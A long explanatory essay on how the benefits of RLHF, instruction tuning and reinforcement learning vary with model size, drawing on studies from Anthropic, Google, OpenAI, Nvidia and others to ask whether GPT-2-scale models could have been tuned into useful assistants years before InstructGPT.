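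Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured a benefit in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They first trained each model to behave as if it had read the prompt, a procedure called context distillation, and then tuned it with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers compared models from before and after reinforcement learning. The two sets of Elo scores form roughly parallel lines when plotted against model size. Equal gains in Elo are equal gains in the log-odds of being preferred, so by this measure preference fine-tuning improved small models about as much as large ones, and there was no threshold size for the benefit.

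Bai and colleagues report that the gain also extended to models more than fifty times smaller than their largest, which in this series means 810 million parameters or fewer. The 810-million-parameter model is close in size to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues tuned in 2019. But Anthropic had pretrained it on 400 billion tokens, which takes about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, nearly as many as the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model took. The result is good evidence that 800 million parameters are enough for a relative gain, but weaker evidence that a model with GPT-2's narrower pretraining would also gain.

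The small models also relied on comparisons that crowdworkers had produced almost entirely while talking to 52-billion-parameter models. Bai and colleagues thought this might make small models hard to train, because their replies look different. The small models did improve, but their training was less stable. When the team trained each policy against a reward model of its own size, its scores from the 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually became poor. The small InstructGPT was also trained with a reward model larger than itself, so a small policy may need a larger reward model to get the full benefit.

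### Small models lost more general ability

The alignment tax depended much more on size. Bai and colleagues gave their models seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and text completion. Without worked examples in the prompt, the smaller models scored lower after preference fine-tuning, a loss Bai and colleagues call "severe". The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher. With worked examples, these two models scored about the same as before fine-tuning.

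There seems to be a threshold somewhere below 13 billion parameters above which preference fine-tuning no longer lowers scores on these tests. But crowdworkers judged that even the small models that lost points had become more helpful.

The test format exaggerated the change. For multiple-choice questions, Bai and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, which tended to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones. They warn that this can misleadingly suggest a sudden jump. They also note that their training comparisons came from 52-billion-parameter models, which may have made the training a better fit for the largest models.

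Askell and colleagues had found a similar pattern from the prompt alone. On two tests of writing Python functions, the 14-conversation prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter ones. On another test, predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores by about the same small amount at every size. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't have erased any skills. The smaller models probably did worse on the Python tests because irrelevant text preceded the problem. Some of the drop in scores after preference fine-tuning may have a similar cause: the model still has the ability but shows it less readily when it behaves as an assistant.

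This kind of tax also depends on the training method. Ouyang and colleagues reduced theirs by mixing ordinary text prediction into reinforcement learning. Anthropic's runs didn't do this, and they used a KL penalty weight of 0.001, a twentieth of the weight in the InstructGPT runs. We therefore can't tell how much of the small models' performance loss a different method would have prevented.

### A threshold that better data may have removed

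Some of the clearest evidence for a size threshold comes from instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on public datasets rephrased as instructions. Instruction tuning uses no human comparisons, so this evidence applies only to the demonstration stage of preference fine-tuning.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, introduced FLAN, the instruction collection that later did poorly as training data for GPT-3 in the InstructGPT study. They tuned Google models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks, then tested them on types of task left out of the tuning. Tuning clearly helped the two largest models but made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse.

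Wei and colleagues suggested, as a possible explanation, that learning 40 tasks might use up a small model's entire capacity, while a large model has enough left to learn to follow instructions in general. If this were right, adding more tasks should have made small models even worse.

Google's next collection, Flan 2022, had 1,836 tasks. The Flan-T5 models trained on it had 80 million, 250 million, 780 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, according to the catalog *Transformer models* (2023). In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned base models of these five sizes on random subsets of the tasks, from 8 tasks up to the full set. They tested the tuned models on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects that the training tasks did not include. Models with 250 million or more parameters kept improving up to the full set, while the 80-million-parameter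 model peaked earlier. If a 250-million-parameter model can benefit from more than 1,800 tasks, 40 tasks are unlikely to use up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model.

Model capacity still mattered somewhat. On tasks included in the training, scores peaked at around 200 training tasks and then fell as additional tasks took up more of the model's capacity. Larger models peaked later, and their scores fell less.

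Longpre and colleagues also trained the same 3-billion-parameter base model on different collections and on versions of Flan 2022 with one component removed. The table gives the percentage of MMLU questions each resulting model answered correctly.

| Training data for the 3-billion-parameter model | No worked examples in the prompt | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Flan 2021 | 41.4 | 34.8 |
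| Flan 2022 | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| Flan 2022 without step-by-step reasoning | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Flan 2022 without prompts that contain worked examples | 47.3 | 38.7 |
| Flan 2022 without balancing the sources | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| Flan 2022 without reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 |

In a reversed task, the model gets the answer and must produce the question. Without these tasks, the model lost almost all of its gain over the 2021 collection on prompts without worked examples. With the full recipe, the 3-billion-parameter model also beat OPT-IML-Max, a 175-billion-parameter model tuned on a rival collection, which scored 49.1 and 47.1. The two started from different base models, so the win can't be due to the data alone.

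These results don't prove that better data would have made tuning work for the 8-billion-parameter model of 2021. The later models had a different design and different pretraining, and the experiments that varied the number of tasks compared tuned models only with each other. The tests also differed. The 2021 average included tasks, such as choosing the most likely ending of a story, that already resemble text prediction, so instructions add little. Even at 137 billion parameters, FLAN beat its untuned base model on only three of seven such tasks.

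Still, a team that took the 2021 result as a general rule about model size would have given up on small models too early. Other researchers were already tuning small models. MetaICL, an October 2021 project in Longpre and colleagues' timeline, tuned a 770-million-parameter GPT-2 on about 140 tasks.

Better data can improve a small model without making it good. *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (2023) compared Flan-T5 models on answering questions and on identifying relationships between people or things in a text. Scores rose with size up to 780 million parameters, but the three models below a billion still did not perform very well. Size still affected how useful a model was in absolute terms, even after the apparent size threshold for relative gains had disappeared.

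### Abilities that tuning did not add

Some tasks remain too hard for small models even after tuning. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) gave models a sentence with up to ten offensive words and written feedback asking them to remove up to three specific ones. An answer counted only if it matched the correct sentence exactly. The parameter counts are outside estimates because OpenAI had not published the sizes of the models it sold.

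| Model | Estimated parameters | Untuned GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 350 million | 1.0% (±0.3) | 1.6% (±0.3) |
| Babbage | 1.3 billion | 1.1% (±0.3) | 2.5% (±0.4) |
| Curie | 6.7 billion | 8.7% (±0.8) | 5.4% (±0.6) |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 38.5% (±1.3) | 35.6% (±1.3) |

Tuning made far less difference than size. It may have helped Babbage slightly and appears to have hurt Curie, while the two Davinci scores are too close to tell apart. People preferred the small InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's on everyday requests, but the same kind of tuning didn't teach it to make an exact edit. This fits the view that reinforcement learning brings out what a model can already do.

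The steep rise between Curie and Davinci is partly due to the all-or-nothing scoring, as in the earlier example of an answer that depends on ten choices. If the correct sentence has 20 tokens and errors are independent, scores of 1.1%, 8.7% and 38.5% correspond to 80%, 89% and 95% accuracy per token, which is a more gradual improvement.

Model size matters more for methods that use a model to help with its own training. Scheurer and colleagues concluded that only the largest models could use written feedback reliably, so they used those models in a second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts. They wrote feedback on 100 summaries, had the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT revise each one 20 times, kept the revision closest to the feedback and trained GPT-3 on the results. Judges preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time (±5). Stiennon and colleagues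 had reached higher win rates with smaller models, but they used about 65,000 comparisons.

A large model may therefore need far fewer labels, which is the trade-off Schulman described. Askell and colleagues found something similar in reward models. They first trained these on millions of public judgments, such as votes on Stack Exchange answers, and then on a small number of examples from the task itself. With only 500 pairs from the task, the first stage clearly helped models above about 1 billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models needed the first stage less, so it helped them less. The threshold is therefore for saving labels, and a team with a small model would have had to collect more of them.

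### Why larger models sometimes gain less

In a more recent experiment, the gain shrank as models grew. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tuned policies of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters and measured their accuracy on difficult mathematics, programming and science questions. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average accuracy gain fell from 4.4 percentage points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest.

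One possible reason is that a model that already answers most questions correctly has fewer mistakes left to fix. Differences in room to improve can also make larger models appear to benefit more. Askell and colleagues found that untuned models wrote more toxic text as they got larger, so when the prompt was toxic, the large models had more toxicity to remove, and the conversations in the prompt removed more of it.

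A rough calculation suggests that limited headroom does not fully explain the result of Hou and colleagues. In a run with four sampled answers per prompt, the 9-billion-parameter policy's average rose from 32.3% to 36.8%, or 0.20 in log-odds. For the same increase in log-odds to add only 1.9 points, the 200-billion-parameter policy would have had to start at about 88%, which is implausibly high for a 2024 model on tests this hard.

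The reward model may be a bigger limit. It was more than three times the size of the smallest policy but less than a sixth of the size of the largest. As a policy improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to spot, and it can't learn to avoid them if the reward model can't tell them from correct answers. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate rewards explain the shrinking gain. But the gain also shrank with policy size when they used a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so if they are right, even the larger reward model was not accurate enough.

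A larger reward model did help the 9-billion-parameter policy with reasoning. With four answers per prompt, the average gain on the same three tests was 2.8 points with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and 4.5 with the 32-billion-parameter one. On AlignBench, a test of general chat, the smaller reward model gave better results. The team attributes this to noise in human preferences, which a larger reward model may fit.

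In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report from the chipmaker Nvidia, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of reward model size more thoroughly by training a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best style-corrected score on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat requests whose answers an AI model judges. It also gave about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition than the smallest, while programming results differed by less than 1%.

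The 7-billion-parameter reward model led the policy to write longer answers, which raised its uncorrected ArenaHard score much more than its style-corrected score. Runs with this reward model also tended to collapse. Changing how the losses were averaged and limiting extreme rewards moved the best version before a collapse from step 350 to step 950, and raised the style-corrected score from 43.1 to 45.8. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these changes. Better methods could therefore make up for part of the weakness of a small reward model.

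The result of a size comparison depends on how researchers size the reward model. If they hold it fixed, the larger policies may become too capable for it to score reliably. If they scale it with the policy, as Huang and colleagues did in the Pythia reproduction, the smallest policies are trained with the weakest reward models, and a failure caused by the reward model may look like a limit of the policy.

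### Opposite slopes from the same training

Wang and colleagues also tuned 8- and 14-billion-parameter models with the same method and 72-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives the models' scores before and after preference fine-tuning. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and IFEval tests whether answers follow precise instructions, such as a word limit.

| Test | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
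|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (chat) | 71.7 → 89.9 (+18.2) | 73.9 → 93.1 (+19.2) |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 → 67.3 (+10.6) | 63.1 → 72.3 (+9.2) |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 71.6 → 75.1 (+3.5) | 81.1 → 81.8 (+0.7) |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 66.3 → 45.5 (−20.8) | 68.6 → 56.2 (−12.4) |

The larger model gained more in chat and less in mathematics. This is still true when gains are measured in log-odds to account for how much room each model had to improve. In chat, the smaller model gained 1.26 and the larger 1.56, while in mathematics they gained 0.18 and 0.05. Their gains in programming were nearly equal, at 0.45 and 0.42. The mathematics result is the least reliable, since the competition has only 30 problems and the two gains differ by less than one problem.

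Both models became worse at following precise instructions, but the larger one declined less, as in Anthropic's tests of general ability. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the reward model, which gave higher scores to responses with qualities people like, even when those qualities conflicted with the exact wording of the request.

The comparison covers only two model sizes, less than a factor of two apart, so it can't locate a threshold. It does show that, even for the same models and the same training, how the benefit changes with size depends on how the benefit is measured. OpenAI's experiments from 2019 to 2022 mainly measured whether people preferred the tuned model's answers. Among these size comparisons, the closest to that measure is Anthropic's test with crowdworkers, in which small models gained about as much as large ones.

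## What later methods get out of small models

If missing methods held GPT-2 back, its original weights should do much better with methods from a few years later. In *LaMini-LM*, Wu, Waheed and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 models of 124 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters on 2.58 million instructions with answers generated by gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT. They used only supervised fine-tuning, so their results show what demonstrations can do for GPT-2 but not what human preferences would add.

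### GPT-2 with a stronger teacher

The team also trained newer and larger base models on the same data. The table gives average scores on 15 standard tests, such as judging the sentiment of a film review or answering a science question. The last column counts made-up answers to 40 questions that a model should decline to answer, such as what color George Washington's pet unicorn was.

| Base model | Average before tuning | Average after tuning | Failures out of 40 |
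|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 47.4 | 50.6 | 40 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 51.4 | 60.8 | 38 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 53.0 | 63.0 | 35 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 58.3 | 64.7 | 26 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 58.3 | 65.7 | 12 |

The full GPT-2 gained 10 points and ended up ahead of the untuned LLaMA, a 2023 model with more than four times as many parameters. GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, gained less, rising from 54.6 to 59.0. So GPT-2's weights were a reasonable base for this kind of tuning, even compared with later small models.

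The smallest GPT-2 gained much less on some tasks. Its accuracy on sentiment rose from 53% to 85%, but on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, it rose only from 36% to 39%, where guessing gives about 33%. The 774-million-parameter model started at the same 36% and reached 63%. For this task and data, there seems to be a threshold between the two sizes. Testing the untuned models could not have revealed it, because both scored close to chance.

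Good training data greatly reduced LLaMA's made-up answers but helped GPT-2 very little. With the same training data, the full GPT-2 failed on 35 of the 40 questions and LLaMA on 12, although LLaMA had only half as many passes over the data. Alpaca, an earlier chat model built on the same LLaMA weights with about a fiftieth as many examples, failed on all 40, while gpt-3.5-turbo failed on one.

Eight people also graded the models' responses to 114 everyday requests, from A for a satisfying answer to D for an unacceptable one. Larger models tended to get better grades, but all of the tuned models were well behind gpt-3.5-turbo. Wu and colleagues attribute that gap to both the base models and the instruction data. They also describe the models as unsatisfactory at coding, mathematics and logical reasoning.

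Even the better grades are weak evidence that a model is useful. Another of the team's small models, with 738 million parameters, wrote study notes on American history that got a B, the grade for an acceptable answer with minor errors. The notes would have done a student more harm than good. They claimed that the country was created three decades after the invention of the printing press and became independent on April 15, 1787.

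### Whether GPT-2 needed the large teacher

Answers from a stronger model are the most obvious ingredient that a 2019 team lacked, and a smaller experiment gives some idea of how much they mattered. Researchers fine-tuned the full GPT-2 on 52,000 examples from each of three collections, once with the collection's own answers and once with gpt-3.5-turbo's answers to instructions from it. P3, like FLAN, is a collection of public language tasks, while Alpaca consists of more everyday instructions generated by an earlier OpenAI model. The untuned GPT-2 scored 53.0 on the same 15 tests.

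| Source of the 52,000 examples | With the collection's own answers | With gpt-3.5-turbo's answers |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 57.4 | 56.7 |
| P3 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Alpaca | 53.3 | 57.6 |

On the public tasks, GPT-2 gained at least as much without the large teacher. These are single runs, and a difference of a point could easily be noise, but a team in 2019 could probably have got a similar gain from existing datasets. However, a model could do well on these tests without being a useful assistant. Wu and colleagues found that FLAN and P3 helped more on the tests, while everyday instructions mattered more for the human grades. The FLAN and T0 versions of GPT-3 had lost to InstructGPT for much the same reason.

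For everyday requests, the alternative to a large teacher model was paying people to write the answers. Forty contractors each writing 50 short answers a day would need 26 working days to produce 52,000 examples, but more than five years to produce 2.58 million. A well-funded team could have collected the smaller set in 2019, but the larger one became practical only when a model could write the answers.

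Computation was a much smaller obstacle. The instructions and answers come to about 215 million tokens, and the team made five training passes over them. Training the full GPT-2 this way takes about 10¹⁹ operations, or three days on a single V100 at the speed assumed earlier. The team used V100s for some of its experiments.

LaMini-LM is good evidence that GPT-2 could learn to respond to instructions, and that nobody had come close to GPT-2's limits in 2019. But it doesn't show that researchers could have done this with small models alone, because its training data came from gpt-3.5-turbo, which had to be built first.

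### A chat model for $100

Another way to test the missing-methods explanation is to train a model of roughly GPT-2's ability from scratch, using what researchers have learned since. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released code for this in October 2025 as *nanochat*. The code is about 8,000 lines long and produces a small chatbot in about four hours on eight H100s, Nvidia data-center chips from 2022. At $24 an hour for the machine, that costs roughly $100.

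The resulting model has 561 million parameters. Willison (2025), a programmer who described the project on his blog, lists its training data:

- Pretraining uses about 24 gigabytes of text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.
- A middle stage uses 568,000 examples, of which 460,000 are conversations and most of the rest are multiple-choice questions.
- Supervised fine-tuning uses 21,400 examples, including 10,000 conversations and 8,000 school mathematics problems.

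An optional last stage applies reinforcement learning to the mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. None of the stages uses human preferences.

Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 0.222 on CORE, a combined score for base models, against 0.257 for the full GPT-2, so it is a fair stand-in for a slightly weaker GPT-2. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 31.5% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. It also solved 8.5% of a set of simple programming tasks and 4.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised its GSM8K score to 7.6%.

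Karpathy compares using it to "talking to a kindergartener". He also trained a 1.9-billion-parameter version on 38 billion tokens for about $800. It outperforms GPT-2, but he describes models of this kind as naive and silly, and says they make many mistakes and "hallucinate a ton". When Willison asked a copy of the smaller model to talk about dogs, it replied in fluent English that it was a veterinary doctor who had worked with over 1,000 dogs.

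This is about the most direct evidence we have of what a GPT-2-grade assistant would have been like. The model can recognize a request and reply in the right form, which the untuned GPT-3 often failed to do, but it has too little knowledge to be trusted. In 2019 that would have been an impressive demonstration, and perhaps a reason to invest more in tuning, but hardly a product people would use for work.

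The experiment also quantifies the single-machine version of Schulman's claim. Karpathy estimates that the $100 run took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which eight V100s could do in about a day and a half. The $800 model took about 4.3 × 10²⁰, which would take the same eight V100s a little over two weeks. With full hindsight, a few people with one machine could have built a childlike chatbot in 2019, but nothing here suggests they could have built GPT-3.5.

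Some of that hindsight came from larger models. A classifier trained on a 70-billion-parameter model's ratings selected the pages in FineWeb-Edu, and larger models generated much of the conversation data. A 2019 team would have needed people for both jobs. People could have rated web pages and written 10,000 conversations, but 460,000 conversations would have been very expensive.

Better training text has kept making small models cheaper to train. According to a later version of the *nanochat* documentation, by March 2026 training a model to match GPT-2's CORE score took about two hours and $48, while training the original cost about $43,000 in 2019. Newer chips explain part of the difference, but switching to a different training dataset alone cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a larger reduction than the previous two improvements combined.

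A somewhat larger model does noticeably better. One developer adapted the code to train a model with 1.38 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card and published its scores at each stage as *nanochat-d24* (2026).

| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 23.9% | 52.6% | 52.9% |
| MMLU | 23.6% | 35.3% | 35.6% |
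| GSM8K | 0.0% | 10.2% | 16.5% |
| Spelling and counting letters | 0.0% | 79.7% | 87.1% |

The base model scored near 25% on the multiple-choice tests, probably because it didn't answer in the expected format, since supervised fine-tuning can't have taught it that much science. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K then raised the mathematics score by more than half but didn't change the general knowledge score.

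### How little pretraining reinforcement learning needs

When a program can score answers against known solutions, researchers can study the policy separately from the reward model. Careless labeling and reward model errors can't affect the score, so if the policy still fails to learn, that is better evidence that the base model was too weak.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, measured how much pretraining is necessary. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then applied reinforcement learning directly to the copies, without demonstrations, rewarding correct final answers to mathematics problems.

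After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, direct reinforcement learning did about as well as the usual supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It also beat supervised fine-tuning alone when each problem had only one example solution.

Pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is a hundredth of what the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model took. It is also about a quarter of what the full GPT-2 would have needed for one pass over its training text, assuming that text held about 10 billion tokens. By this measure, GPT-2 had more than enough pretraining for reinforcement learning to work on at least some tasks.

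The 18% figure reflects the team's choice to report the runs that worked. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed. The pretraining text was also unusually suitable, because 20% of it was high-quality mathematics. OpenAI had not selected GPT-2's web pages for mathematics, so a GPT-2 trained on them for longer might still have had fewer correct solutions to reinforce.

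The team's results on harder problems suggest that this difference in text matters a lot. On MATH, a test based on competition problems, direct reinforcement learning helped the 1-billion-parameter model less. The team tried two remedies:

- A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the same 50 billion tokens, started from a higher score but did not gain more from reinforcement learning.
- A 1-billion-parameter model with 10 billion extra tokens, heavy in mathematics and reasoning, gained substantially more, and direct reinforcement learning now matched supervised fine-tuning.

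Trying more answers per problem during training did not change the final result. How often the base model found a correct answer within several attempts predicted success.

This fits the formula for the ideal policy. A base model may need some minimum competence at the task, but developers can supply that competence by choosing better training text as well as by adding parameters. GPT-2 may have been too weak for some tasks, but a 2019 team could have fixed that without making it larger.

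The gain from reinforcement learning can peak in a model that is only partly competent, even though the absolute score keeps rising with better pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) varied how many hard problems a model saw in pretraining. Reinforcement learning helped most when the model had seen a limited number of problems that took 7 to 10 operations. It then raised success on problems of 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 percentage points, counting a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts was correct. When pretraining had already covered the 7-to-10-operation problems well, reinforcement learning added little.

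### New abilities or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever does more than make existing answers more frequent. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over many problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When k is large, a model can get credit for a problem it rarely solves, so the score indicates how many of the problems it can solve at all.

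*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to models trained with checkable rewards. The trained models were more often right on a single attempt. But as training went on, they often came to solve a narrower range of problems than the base model when each was allowed many attempts. The team also found that the base model could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms performed similarly, and all fell well short of making full use of the base model's abilities.

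Training on correct answers can reduce the number of problems a model can solve, even as it raises accuracy on a single attempt. If a base model solves each of two test problems on 5% of attempts, it will almost certainly solve both when given 256 attempts at each. If training then raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, single-attempt accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

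Bansal and colleagues dispute that this is a general property of reinforcement learning. They saw the narrowing only when they had first trained the model on example solutions. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, both pass@1 and pass@32 improved, which they call an expansion of what the model can do. They attribute the difference to supervised fine-tuning, which had already shown the model solutions to the same problems and so left less for reinforcement learning to discover.

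But reweighting alone can raise pass@32. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, so its pass@32 is 3%. If training raises its success rate to one in 20, pass@32 becomes 81%. This change requires a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the base model. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can make solutions more likely when they were too rare to appear in 32 attempts, but not that the base model lacked those solutions.

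The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a KL penalty but periodically replaced the frozen reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so the policy could move much further from its starting point than it could have with a fixed reference. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed on every attempt.

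A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so a model that fails every attempt might still be able to produce a solution. But a solution that appears once in a million attempts has no practical use, so a long training run that teaches the model to find it by working through easier problems first has in effect added an ability. The shorter runs that others studied may have ended too early for this to happen.

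ProRL is still poor evidence about GPT-2, because its starting model had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues tested whether such teaching was necessary. They trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions by the large model. On a mathematics competition, the reinforcement-learning copy got 47.0% of problems right on a single attempt, and the fine-tuned copy got 72.6%. On programming problems, they scored 40.2% and 57.2% respectively.

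Yue and colleagues likewise found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, gave a model new patterns of reasoning. Both results support the view that the best small models depended on large ones. The large model finds good solutions through its own training, and the small one learns them with far less compute than it would need to find them itself. A small model's success after distillation therefore shows that it was large enough to hold the skill, but doesn't show that a team without the large model could have taught it that skill.

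### What checkable rewards leave out

The long runs of *ProRL* are a poor guide to how far a 2019 team could have improved GPT-2 with human preferences. A program that compares an answer with the correct one is as reliable after 10,000 steps of training as after 10, but a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy drifts, as happened with the over-optimized summaries of 2020. The early-checkpoint results show that a small policy can learn when the reward is right, but they don't show whether a small reward model can provide such a reward.

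Preferences are easier to learn from in another respect. When only correct answers are rewarded, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. If a model is right 2% of the time on every problem and makes eight attempts at each, about 85% of problems give it no correct answer to reinforce. This may be one reason some of the runs on early checkpoints never began to improve. A labeler can always choose the better of two bad answers, so preference fine-tuning could begin with a weaker model. But labelers may prefer an answer for a reason that doesn't help the model get better at the task, as when GPT-2's labelers rewarded copied sentences.

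The side effects may differ too. In the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered scores on six general tests by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning from human preferences, however, can worsen performance on other tasks, a loss known as an alignment tax. Human preferences affect the tone, length and content of nearly every answer, while a reward for correct mathematics does little to change how a model writes about anything else.

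An assistant has to do more than succeed at one checkable task. The *nanochat-d24* model got better at school mathematics but did not improve on MMLU. Most customer requests to OpenAI's models in 2022 were for writing and brainstorming, which no program can check. For those requests, a 2019 team would have needed human judgments and a base model that sometimes handled them well.

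## What the answer implies about waiting for scale or for ideas

A team in 2019 could have paid for better human judgments but could not have tuned GPT-3 before OpenAI had trained it. The dates of the main steps put an upper limit on how much of the delay could have come from waiting for that model.

| Date | Step | Months after the GPT-2 results |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Preference learning for simulated robots and Atari games | – |
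| 2018 | OpenAI starts a larger team to fine-tune language models | – |
| September 2019 | GPT-2 results | 0 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 paper | 8 |
| September 2020 | Summarization results | 12 |
| January 2021 | Beta version of an instruction-following model | 16 |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT paper | 30 |

GPT-3 models existed by May 2020, so waiting for them can explain at most about 8 of the 30 months between the GPT-2 results and the InstructGPT paper. The wait was probably shorter, because OpenAI had to finish training the models before publishing results from them.

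This share depends heavily on the starting date. Paul Christiano and Alec Radford tried the idea on an LSTM in mid-2017, about 57 months before the InstructGPT paper, and about 35 of those months passed before GPT-3. If the delay is counted from then, a lack of capable models could explain most of it. But for much of those 35 months the team didn't have GPT-2 either, so the longer count is weak evidence about whether GPT-2 was good enough.

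### What the team did in the meantime

Christiano's account in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* begins with a 2015 post about training AI systems on expensive human feedback. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. When he joined OpenAI full-time that year, he considered starting with feedback generated by a program, but Dario Amodei persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

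After that project succeeded, Christiano planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018. He also planned to have a first prototype of amplification, in which people use AI assistants to help them judge harder questions, by about the end of that year. He says both timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic. That fits the dates for language models, since the GPT-2 results came about 27 months after mid-2017, and a schedule 2.5 times shorter would have ended after about 11 months, in spring 2018.

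Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and started the larger team in 2018. He wanted to go beyond RLHF to debate between AI systems. He later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over. The team then refined the method on summarization until it seemed ready for production. Some members, led by Ryan Lowe, began applying it to products and became a separate team, while others studied tasks in which people needed AI help with parts of the problem. Christiano left at the start of 2021.

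By September 2020, OpenAI had both GPT-3 and a method that its developers considered nearly ready to use. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure follows the 2019 and 2020 papers. OpenAI spent the remaining 18 of the 30 months mainly on making a known method work for the wide range of things customers wanted. That took some new ideas, such as mixing text prediction into reinforcement learning, but didn't require a larger model or a new basic method.

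In his short account, Christiano doesn't say how many people worked on each step or how much of their time it took. Some of the delay may have occurred because the team was small and had several projects.

### How much time faster thinking could have saved

Suppose that from September 2019 the researchers could think ten times as fast, and that they still had to wait until May 2020 for GPT-3. If t of the remaining 22 months were thinking, the total would be

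months = 8 + (22 − t) + t/10.

If all 22 months were thinking, thinking ten times faster would cut them to 2.2. Adding the 8 months of waiting gives a total of about 10 months instead of 30. Even infinitely fast thinking would still leave those 8 months.

The table uses different values for the share of the work that was thinking. The last column assumes that GPT-2 was good enough, so all 30 months were spent working rather than waiting.

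| Share of work that was thinking | Total months, waiting for GPT-3 | Total months, no wait needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.2 | 3.0 |
| 75% | 15.2 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 20.1 | 16.5 |
| 25% | 25.1 | 23.3 |

If half of the work was thinking, the totals differ by less than 4 months depending on whether the team had to wait for GPT-3. The share of the work that was thinking affects the totals much more.

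The 10-month figure is too optimistic because much of the work, most clearly the labeling, was not thinking. If a contractor needed 20 minutes to write each of the 13,000 demonstrations and 15 minutes to rank the answers to each of the 33,000 prompts used for the reward model, the labeling would have taken about 12,600 hours, or roughly eight full-time weeks for 40 contractors. More contractors would have finished sooner, but the researchers had to screen and train each one.

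This estimate also assumes that the team needed each label only once. But Ouyang and colleagues collected some of their comparisons on outputs from policies they had already tuned, so that labeling could start only after a round of training, and later training had to wait for it. Errors in the instructions would have added more rounds. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast would still have to wait for the labels.

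Single training runs were a smaller obstacle. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 V100s could have completed the reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model in about a day and a half. But a team that tries many settings has to wait for many runs, and it can't choose later settings well until it has seen the earlier results.

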